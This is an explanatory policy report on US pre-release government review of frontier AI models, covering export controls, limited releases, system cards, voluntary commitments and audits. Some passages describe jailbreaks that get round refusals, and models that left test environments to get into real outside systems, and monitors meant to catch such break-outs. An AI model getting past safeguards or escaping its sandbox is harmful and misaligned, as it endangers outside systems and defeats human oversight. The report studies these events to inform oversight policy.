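Suppose instead that Halden delivers on time but replaces the model on the morning of day 20. The hacking tests are finished by then and the safeguard tests are half done, but they were run on a model that Halden no longer plans to release. Restarting the tests would take 16 days, but only three remain before the checking and reporting begin.

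How much this matters depends on the change. If Halden has only added a filter that blocks more requests, the hacking results still apply and the specialists need to repeat only the safeguard tests. If it has trained the model further, the testers could use the three days to run a sample of the hacking tasks on both versions. If the scores were similar, the old results would be a fair guide to the new version. If the new version did much better, officials would need more time. If Halden refused to give them that time, they should state clearly in their report that they tested an earlier version.

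### Choosing trusted partners

When Anthropic released Mythos in April, the company picked its own partners. Section 3(b)(iii) of the order lets a developer "collaborate" with the government on the choice, but it doesn't specify who decides if the two disagree. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order doesn't define "other trusted partners" either.

WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent officials a list of customers for GPT-5.6 in June and got feedback on it. OpenAI executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House approved the names. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, about 20 organisations received the model at first. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

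In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE. A source told CNBC that the programme would have the White House approve which companies could use new models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. That would go further than the order, which gives officials a say in the choice but no veto.

The choice of partners matters because partners get a head start on attackers. If one bank gets the model in April and its competitor gets it in May, the second bank is more exposed for a month through no fault of its own. The first can also start building products with the model sooner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

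Officials could use that demand to reward friends or punish critics. Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who thought the order was a step in the right direction overall, told PBS that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. It could reject a developer's most important customers while approving a competitor's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the government may also ask partners for sensitive information and a commitment to continue working with it.

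Liu's paper for the Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A small firm whose software runs thousands of water plants could then qualify ahead of a much larger company that protects only itself. Officials would still have discretion, but a rejected firm could point to any criterion it met. Publishing the criteria wouldn't reveal partners' names. The criteria should also state whether foreign governments qualify, which was still unclear in August, according to Axios.

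### Why a company would join or refuse

Early access benefits a developer most directly by making its customers safer at launch and reducing the blame it gets for attacks. In May, sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they wanted to get defensive tools to defenders faster and hoped that cooperation would avoid "more draconian steps".

Goodwill has commercial value too, because the agencies that test models also buy them. Trump's June directive to the national security agencies called for "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and a diverse group of suppliers, according to Defense One. A developer that cooperates on testing gets to know the officials who might later become its customers.

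The review can also warn a company of faults early. Government testers may know methods of attack that Halden's staff don't, so Halden could learn of ways round its model's refusals before they become public. The order doesn't guarantee that officials will share what they find, so Halden should hand over the model only if it has a right to see the findings on its safeguards.

*White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review* (Hale, 2026) reported that by late June, OpenAI, Google and others had submitted models and the White House was urging Meta to do the same. A company that stays out after its main competitors have joined may look as if it has something to hide. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that some industry representatives saw a risk in releasing a model without the review.

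The obvious drawback is delay. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The actual delay may be shorter, because developers can do other launch work during the review. If Halden needs three weeks to prepare its servers and write the system card, a 30-day review that starts as soon as the model is finished adds only about nine days. But if the model has to be closer to launch before the review can begin, less of this work will be left to do during it.

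Leaks would do more lasting damage. A competitor that learned of a delay could bring its own launch forward, and a thief who got the weights could keep them for good. The risk grows with the number of people involved, and the framework reportedly spreads the review across several offices.

Halden's lawyers would also worry about subpoenas. A nondisclosure agreement doesn't normally defeat one, so a congressional committee or a court could demand the findings. If officials warned Halden in March that its model was good at attacking water plants, and someone used it for such an attack in June, the victims' lawyers would want the report as proof that Halden knew. Classifying the report might keep it from them, but Halden couldn't count on that. A nervous company might ask for an oral briefing instead of a written report, which would leave its engineers with less to work from when they tried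 to fix the problem.

The government could also use the review as leverage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether officials might impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cited a source who said that in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. A company that submits a model voluntarily may find it hard to launch without the government's approval.

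Finally, a cooperative company may lose time to competitors that stay out, most clearly Chinese developers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The argument is weaker for American competitors, since the largest have mostly cooperated.

The case for joining seems stronger for a large developer of closed models. It probably has a CAISI agreement and wants government customers, and it can do much of its launch work during the review. It has more reason to fear officials' leverage over it than the 30-day delay. A smaller company with one product and little cash could reasonably decide not to join, because a month without revenue would hurt it more and it would have less power to negotiate the terms.

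### Open-weight developers

Before release, an open-weight developer can agree to almost everything that a closed one can. It can deliver a nearly final version, wait 30 days, give partners early access under contract and strengthen the safeguards if the testers find a fault.

An open-weight developer can keep far fewer promises about a model after releasing it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall those copies, see who is using them or make anyone install a corrected version. Users can also train the safeguards away. A closed developer that learns of a fault after release can fix it on its own servers, but an open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope people switch. Review before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model, because it is the developer's last chance to act on the testers' findings while it still controls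 the weights.

The framework left out open models. According to Axios' account of the August briefing, the text also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth", as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. Leaving open models out lets developers release them sooner, but the government may not test the models it most wants other countries to adopt.

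*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the industry at the same briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. By 13 August the White House was reportedly preparing to include them (*White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, PYMNTS, 2026). Two months later, Conner still listed the framework's coverage among the open questions.

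Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would choose closed models that looked "government-approved". The order doesn't exclude open models, so such a company could ask the government for a determination under section 3(b)(i), or ask CAISI for a testing agreement. If it gets either, it should finish the review before it uploads the weights, and leave its partners enough time to install their fixes.

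## How a voluntary review affects a model's release

### Five responses to a worrying result

Suppose a review goes badly for Halden, the invented company. The testers find that its model hacks better than any model on sale, and that users can get past its refusals by spreading a request over several messages. Halden can release the model as planned, add safeguards, release it in stages, delay it or withhold it.

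Better safeguards could fix the refusals, but they would also block some honest users. A staged release gives defenders a head start when the main worry is what the model can do. A delay helps only if Halden has something to repair in the meantime. Withholding the model makes sense when no available safeguard would contain it, but it is the most expensive choice, because Halden has already paid for the training.

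Under Executive Order 14409, Halden makes this choice itself. Officials can ask for a delay or comment on the list of partners, but they can stop the release only if another law gives them that power. In July a White House official told Axios that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

The two sides would have less to argue about if they settled before the tests which findings would lead to which response. Halden's written criteria might look like this:

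| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The model scores below the threshold and testers find no serious fault | Release as planned |
| A fault gives users only what weaker public models already give them | Release as planned and fix the fault in the next update |
| A fault opens up many kinds of attack | Add safeguards, and delay until the testers have tried again |
| The model scores above the threshold but its safeguards hold | Release to trusted partners first, then to the public on a fixed date |
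| The model scores above the threshold and its safeguards keep failing | Withhold |

Somebody still has to judge how serious a fault is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The company is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The four criteria are how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people could find it.

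Under the draft, a jailbreak is severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or money an attacker needs, according to SecurityBrief UK. This standard loosens as models improve, because once one company has released a model that can write a certain kind of attack, its competitors can call the same fault in their own models minor. Officials who adopt the scale could prevent this by comparing each jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date.

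### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent weeks before the launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

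On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

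Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department send a company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that the company needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

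The letter contained no specific reason for the restriction. Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify some software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5.

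Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has given a different account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how their work justified a worldwide ban. Commerce could clear this up by publishing the assessment.

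Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval.

Access came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 blocked. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

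In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases, according to 9to5Mac. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier stops that technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The model was therefore slightly less useful when customers got it back, although Anthropic considered the security gap minor.

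### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limited preview as a step taken "at their request". The company objected to the arrangement becoming a long-term default, arguing that the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. By OpenAI's assessment, the model did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

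CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported, citing a source, that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. The White House disputed the description, and an official said that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

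Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that day that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026). He didn't list them, so outsiders can't judge whether the extra fortnight made the model safer or whether OpenAI would have made the same changes anyway.

### Releases since the framework

Altman predicted in July that the next review would go more smoothly, and it seems to have. The administration reviewed GPT-6 Astra, which reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, before its release on 3 September. Altman called the review a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the government had requested no changes (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

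OpenAI still released Astra in stages. Business users in its Daybreak programme got the model first, and the company planned a version with added cybersecurity guardrails for paying ChatGPT subscribers. Both versions block the most advanced hacking abilities. Officials requested no changes to Astra, even though they had held up a less dangerous model. OpenAI may have learned what officials wanted and put the safeguards in place beforehand, or the officials may have become less demanding. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the framework is unpublished.

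A developer may also hold a model back on its own. Later in September, OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 amid security worries, Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

The order doesn't require anyone to announce a review or its result. The public knows about Astra's review because OpenAI's executives chose to talk about it. If a developer says nothing about a review of a newer model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, outsiders can't conclude that the government cleared the model or that the developer skipped the process.

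### Whether this is licensing in practice

Critics on the left and right argue that the voluntary scheme is really a licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case at length, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a technology think tank on the right, had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June. Their argument comes down to three premises:

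1. The government can impose heavy costs on a developer whose release it dislikes.
2. It has already done so.
3. Developers now wait for its approval before they release a model.

The Anthropic case proves the first premise, whether or not Lutnick's letter was lawful. The company disabled its best models within hours because it could not risk criminal penalties while a court considered the letter. Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

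The second premise is true, but it supports the conclusion less well than it seems to. Anthropic had given the government access before the launch, so Commerce was not punishing it for skipping a review. A licensed company can normally sell its product until the regulator finds a breach of the terms, but Anthropic got no such protection for cooperating. This is worse for a developer than licensing, because the government can still intervene in a launch after a good review.

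The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from OpenAI, which waited 13 days to release GPT-5.6 widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes a source who said the government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

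Defenders of the scheme can correctly reply that export-control powers are older than the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But it had never sent one as broad as the Anthropic directive, which covered every foreign national in the world. The age of the power also matters little to a developer deciding whether to join the scheme. Kessler connected the old power to the new process when he described what might happen to companies that stayed out.

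Section 3(c) of the order disclaims licensing, which is another reply to the critics, but the clause doesn't cover the different law Lutnick relied on. The critics are also describing what officials do, and officials can defeat a disclaimer's purpose without violating its wording.

The White House can also point out that the companies agreed, but OpenAI's acceptance of limits on GPT-5.6 is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse. It accepted them two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor's models offline, and it publicly complained about them at the time. OpenAI did have its own reasons to cooperate, such as its government customers, and it was content with the later review of Astra.

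"Licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It is less clearly right for the scheme as a whole, because no developer is known to have released a covered model after openly refusing a review. If one did and the government took no action, the critics' case would look much weaker. The Foundation for American Innovation also pointed out in June that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval, which a licensing law would normally specify. For now, officials can informally hold up a release, with no public standard for doing so.

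### What a blocked developer can do

If officials have only asked Halden to wait, it can say no. It would have trouble suing over the request, because a request doesn't change its legal position. If Commerce sends Halden a letter like the one Anthropic received, the company can apply for a licence, but the officials who wrote the letter would probably decide the application. The department's regulations also generally allow an appeal to Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, but he would be reviewing a letter signed by his boss.

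Halden could then go to court, where it would have good arguments. Commerce can control access to a model only if that access counts as an export, or as a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress is considering a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing law doesn't cover it.

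Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that a technology is not released just because someone could gain access to it. Commerce could answer that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its replies to huge numbers of questions. That argument would probably fail, according to the essay, because giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export under the regulations, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

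Halden would face two other obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency, so Halden would have to argue that the department had gone beyond its powers altogether or had violated the Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security.

The larger problem is that a court may not rule before the controls end. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company called Fable 5 integral to its platform and argued that the government had exceeded the export-control statute. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts that Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later and Legion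 dropped the case. No judge ruled on whether the letter was lawful, so Commerce could still send the same letter to another developer.

The government can end a case this way even after a court has ruled. In 2007, while an applicant's appeal was pending, the State Department ended its policy of refusing that applicant export licences. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. Halden's best chance of a ruling would be to ask for an emergency order in the first few days, before the two sides reach a deal. But a company may not want to sue the government while negotiating with it to return a model to the market.

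Congress can help later developers more than it can help the one whose model is blocked. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than rules that apply equally to everyone. Members had some leverage, because Kessler's bureau was asking them to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. They could attach conditions to the money or rewrite the statute, but either would take months, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

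### What a fair procedure would add

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process for doing so. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. Both therefore disagree with the administration mostly about procedure.

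The first improvement would be written reasons. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the directive and found that other models could do the same things, but it couldn't be sure that the report covered all of the government's reasons. With written reasons, it would have known exactly which claims to answer. Sharing a jailbreak with the developer carries little risk, since the developer has to know about it to fix it. The government could publish a version of its reasons after the fix was in place, leaving out anything classified.

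Requiring officials to give written reasons would also make favouritism easier to catch. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and denies it to the Democratic National Committee. This would be harder to do if officials had to explain in writing why they had treated two applicants differently.

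A statute should also limit how long a restriction lasts. The government can't wait for a hearing in an emergency, so a restriction might take effect at once but lapse after, say, 14 days unless officials produced evidence that the danger remained. Without the evidence requirement, they might renew every restriction out of caution, because they would get the blame for an attack but not for a delayed launch. Under this rule, the controls on Fable 5 would have ended on 26 June unless Lutnick had justified keeping them.

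An appeal has to be faster than the restriction it challenges, or it will end as Legion's did. A judge with a security clearance could hear the developer and the government within a week, with technical advice from someone who worked for neither. The judge should also be able to consider whether a narrower measure would have been enough. For example, Commerce could have required Anthropic to block the technique in Amazon's report without cutting off every foreign user.

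Some of this could be done without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category for items that the export-control list doesn't yet cover. The bureau would first have to identify the technical features that make a model a concern. Halden could then compare its model with that description months before launch, and the same description would apply to its competitors' models.

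## Public disclosure and outside audits of companies

Even with a fair procedure for blocking releases, the public would depend on developers for most of what it knows about a model. Developers publish most of this information in system cards, and they decide what to include, apart from what some state laws require.

### What a useful system card contains

Suppose Halden, the invented company, publishes a card with this passage about hacking:

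> In our own tests, the model refused 99 percent of harmful hacking requests. We judge that it poses no severe cyber risk. Government and private experts also tested the model before release. We have left out some details for security reasons.

Even if all four sentences are true, a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would learn very little from them. The table shows the passage with annotations.

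| What a reader needs | What Halden wrote | What Halden should add |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model tested | "The model" | The version, and whether customers get the same one |
| Methods | "Our own tests" | The number and source of the requests, the attempts allowed and who judged the answers |
| Results with uncertainty | "99 percent" | The raw count, a margin of error and the scores without safeguards |
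| Safeguards | Only the refusal rate | Which filters and monitoring are running, and for which customers |
| Outside testers' findings | Experts "also tested" it | Who they were, how long they had, what access they got and what they found |
| What the company withheld | "Some details" | The subject of each omission and the reason for it |
| Later incidents | Nothing | Dated updates, including corrections to the original results |

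The raw count matters because a 99 percent refusal rate could mean 99 refusals out of 100 requests or 990 out of 1,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 94.6 percent to almost 100 percent in the first case, and from about 98.2 to 99.5 percent in the second.

Even a precise refusal rate can mislead, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Halden should therefore also publish the results of tests in which people made repeated attempts.

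Companies need to word outside testers' findings carefully. Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 was consistent with Amazon's report of a narrower technique, but a customer who missed the word "universal" could have thought the testers had found nothing. Model cards should also list the smaller faults that testers find.

Until Halden has fixed the problem, it has a good reason not to publish how spreading a request over several messages gets around the model's refusals. It can still write that testers found a way around them and that it will describe the method after the fix. If its agreement with the government forbids even that, it can write that officials tested the model and that it is not allowed to publish their findings. Readers will then know not to assume that the unpublished findings were good.

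A card also needs updating because the developer may have been wrong about its own tests. In one set of tests, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online, and three models got into the real systems of three organisations. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, recounts that the earliest incidents happened in April and that Anthropic found them only in late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. If Anthropic had written a card in May, it could have described those tests inaccurately without knowing it.

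### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In the White House commitments of July 2023, developers had promised to publish much of this information. They made eight commitments in all. They promised to test models before release with help from independent experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

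The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind its competitors could have kept releasing models that the promises didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

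At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from Asia, Europe, North America and the Middle East signed a further set of promises. The signatories included China's Zhipu AI and xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments in 2023. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, each company would publish an outline of how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model in extreme cases where they could not reduce the risks sufficiently. This second promise went further than the White House commitments, but it left each company to judge what was sufficient.

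### How companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked the 2023 commitments against what all 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. For example, public reporting became seven indicators, including whether the company reported its model's limitations and whether it reported safety evaluations. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

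Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, though two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague promises, such as a general commitment to "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, and Apple came last with 4. The scorers disagreed so often that a one-point gap means little, though their disagreement can't easily account for a gap of 20. The original seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged well under 50 percent. The researchers suspect that the promises better matched what the first group was already doing.

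Results also varied a great deal between promises:

- All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. OpenAI, the top scorer, got no point for reporting limitations.
- Companies averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero.
- Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through their 2024 testing agreements.

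In an earlier check, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories directly. Wang and colleagues report that six replied, and that the magazine found more progress on testing and watermarks than on sharing information or reporting to the public. The two studies used different evidence and broadly agree, which makes their shared findings more credible.

### Why a score can be too low or too high

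A zero in the 2025 study meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company had broken its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company could have protected its model weights very well and withheld the details to avoid helping thieves. The 17 percent average on weight security is therefore weak evidence of poor security. It is better evidence of poor disclosure, because at least one company managed to publish something on each of the three weight-security indicators.

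Scores can also make a company look better than it is. Several firms got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and pictures because they made no models that produced either. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

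Another limit is that the researchers had to rely on the companies' own statements. If a developer claimed that its test machines were offline and was mistaken, as Anthropic was, a scorer reading its documents would have given it the point. The scores also can't show whether a promise changed anything, since a company that had always tested its models would score as well as one that started because of the pledge.

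Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises specify what evidence would prove a company had kept them, and that each promise suit the company making it. In 2023, some signatories promised to protect model weights even though they largely didn't develop models. The researchers also suggest that each company publish a progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

### What six companies signed in September 2026

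The Accord, whose text bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", contains four promises, which it calls "layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording:

1. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
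2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking was clearly a response to earlier incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

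Much of the accord's text came from Meta, one of the companies it covers. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

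Zuckerberg and Huang both signed it, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both had done better than Nvidia on the 2023 promises:

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments, from Wang and colleagues | Signed the Accord |
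|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | No |
| Amazon | 67% | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Did not sign in 2023 | Yes |

A list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies disclose most, because a signatory could have weak controls, and Microsoft and Amazon could have the same controls as signatories without signing.

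The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring continuing outside checks and making named people inside the company responsible for fixing problems. It is also better targeted because it covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. But it drops the promise to report to the public. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four promises requires the company to publish them. The Accord nevertheless predicts that the audits will give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

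Trump called the agreement "morally binding", a phrase with no legal effect. American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if each side gives something in exchange, and the administration promised the companies nothing in the text. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing the agreement. Trump also seemed doubtful about outside inspection, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

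### What an auditor would need

An auditor first needs a standard to audit against. The Accord's standard is that a control is "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose Halden has a monitoring system that should catch its models when they try to break out of a test environment. The auditor plants 200 imitation break-outs in the records, and the system catches 180, so its true detection rate is probably between 86 and 94 percent. If Halden's target was 80 percent, the system is operating as intended and could pass the audit, even if a sensible standard for such a dangerous model would be 99 percent and the system falls far short of it.

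In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which means the companies would write the standards they are audited against. They should contribute because they know the technology best, but somebody with no model to sell should make the final decision. CAISI already tests these companies' models and could publish a minimum standard for monitoring, even if the companies remained free to ignore it.

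Because the Accord covers training as well as deployment, the auditor also needs to see the monitoring records from training, unreleased versions of the model, and the company's internal incident reports. Staff should be able to talk to the auditor without a manager present. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An auditor would probably have missed those concerns by reading only the company's written policies, but might have learned of them in time by interviewing staff.

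Auditors find it difficult to be independent of a company that pays them. Financial auditors have the same problem, and American law limits it by barring them from selling many other services to the companies they audit and by making the board's audit committee, not the managers, responsible for hiring them. An AI auditor could follow both rules. It should also avoid owning shares in the developer or depending on it for free use of its models. A fixed term of several years would help, because an auditor whose contract is up for renewal every year has a reason to report favorably on the developer.

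The board committee also has a weakness, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the independent directors serve only as long as he wants them to. They might still object to a dangerous launch, but they would risk losing their seats.

Finally, the auditor needs to be free to publish. Halden can reasonably ask for time to fix a fault and for the removal of details that would help attackers or competitors, but it should not be able to edit the conclusions. The contract should set a date for a public summary of what the auditor tested, what Halden refused to show, and which faults remain. It should also let the auditor announce that it has resigned or been dismissed. Listed American companies already have to disclose a change of financial auditor, because investors may want to know whether the company and the auditor disagreed.

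This would be expensive for a small developer, but the six signatories can afford it. Their first audits will show how seriously they take the promise.

### How a promise can acquire legal force

A company that breaks its promises under the Accord may also break a law if it tells people that it is keeping them.

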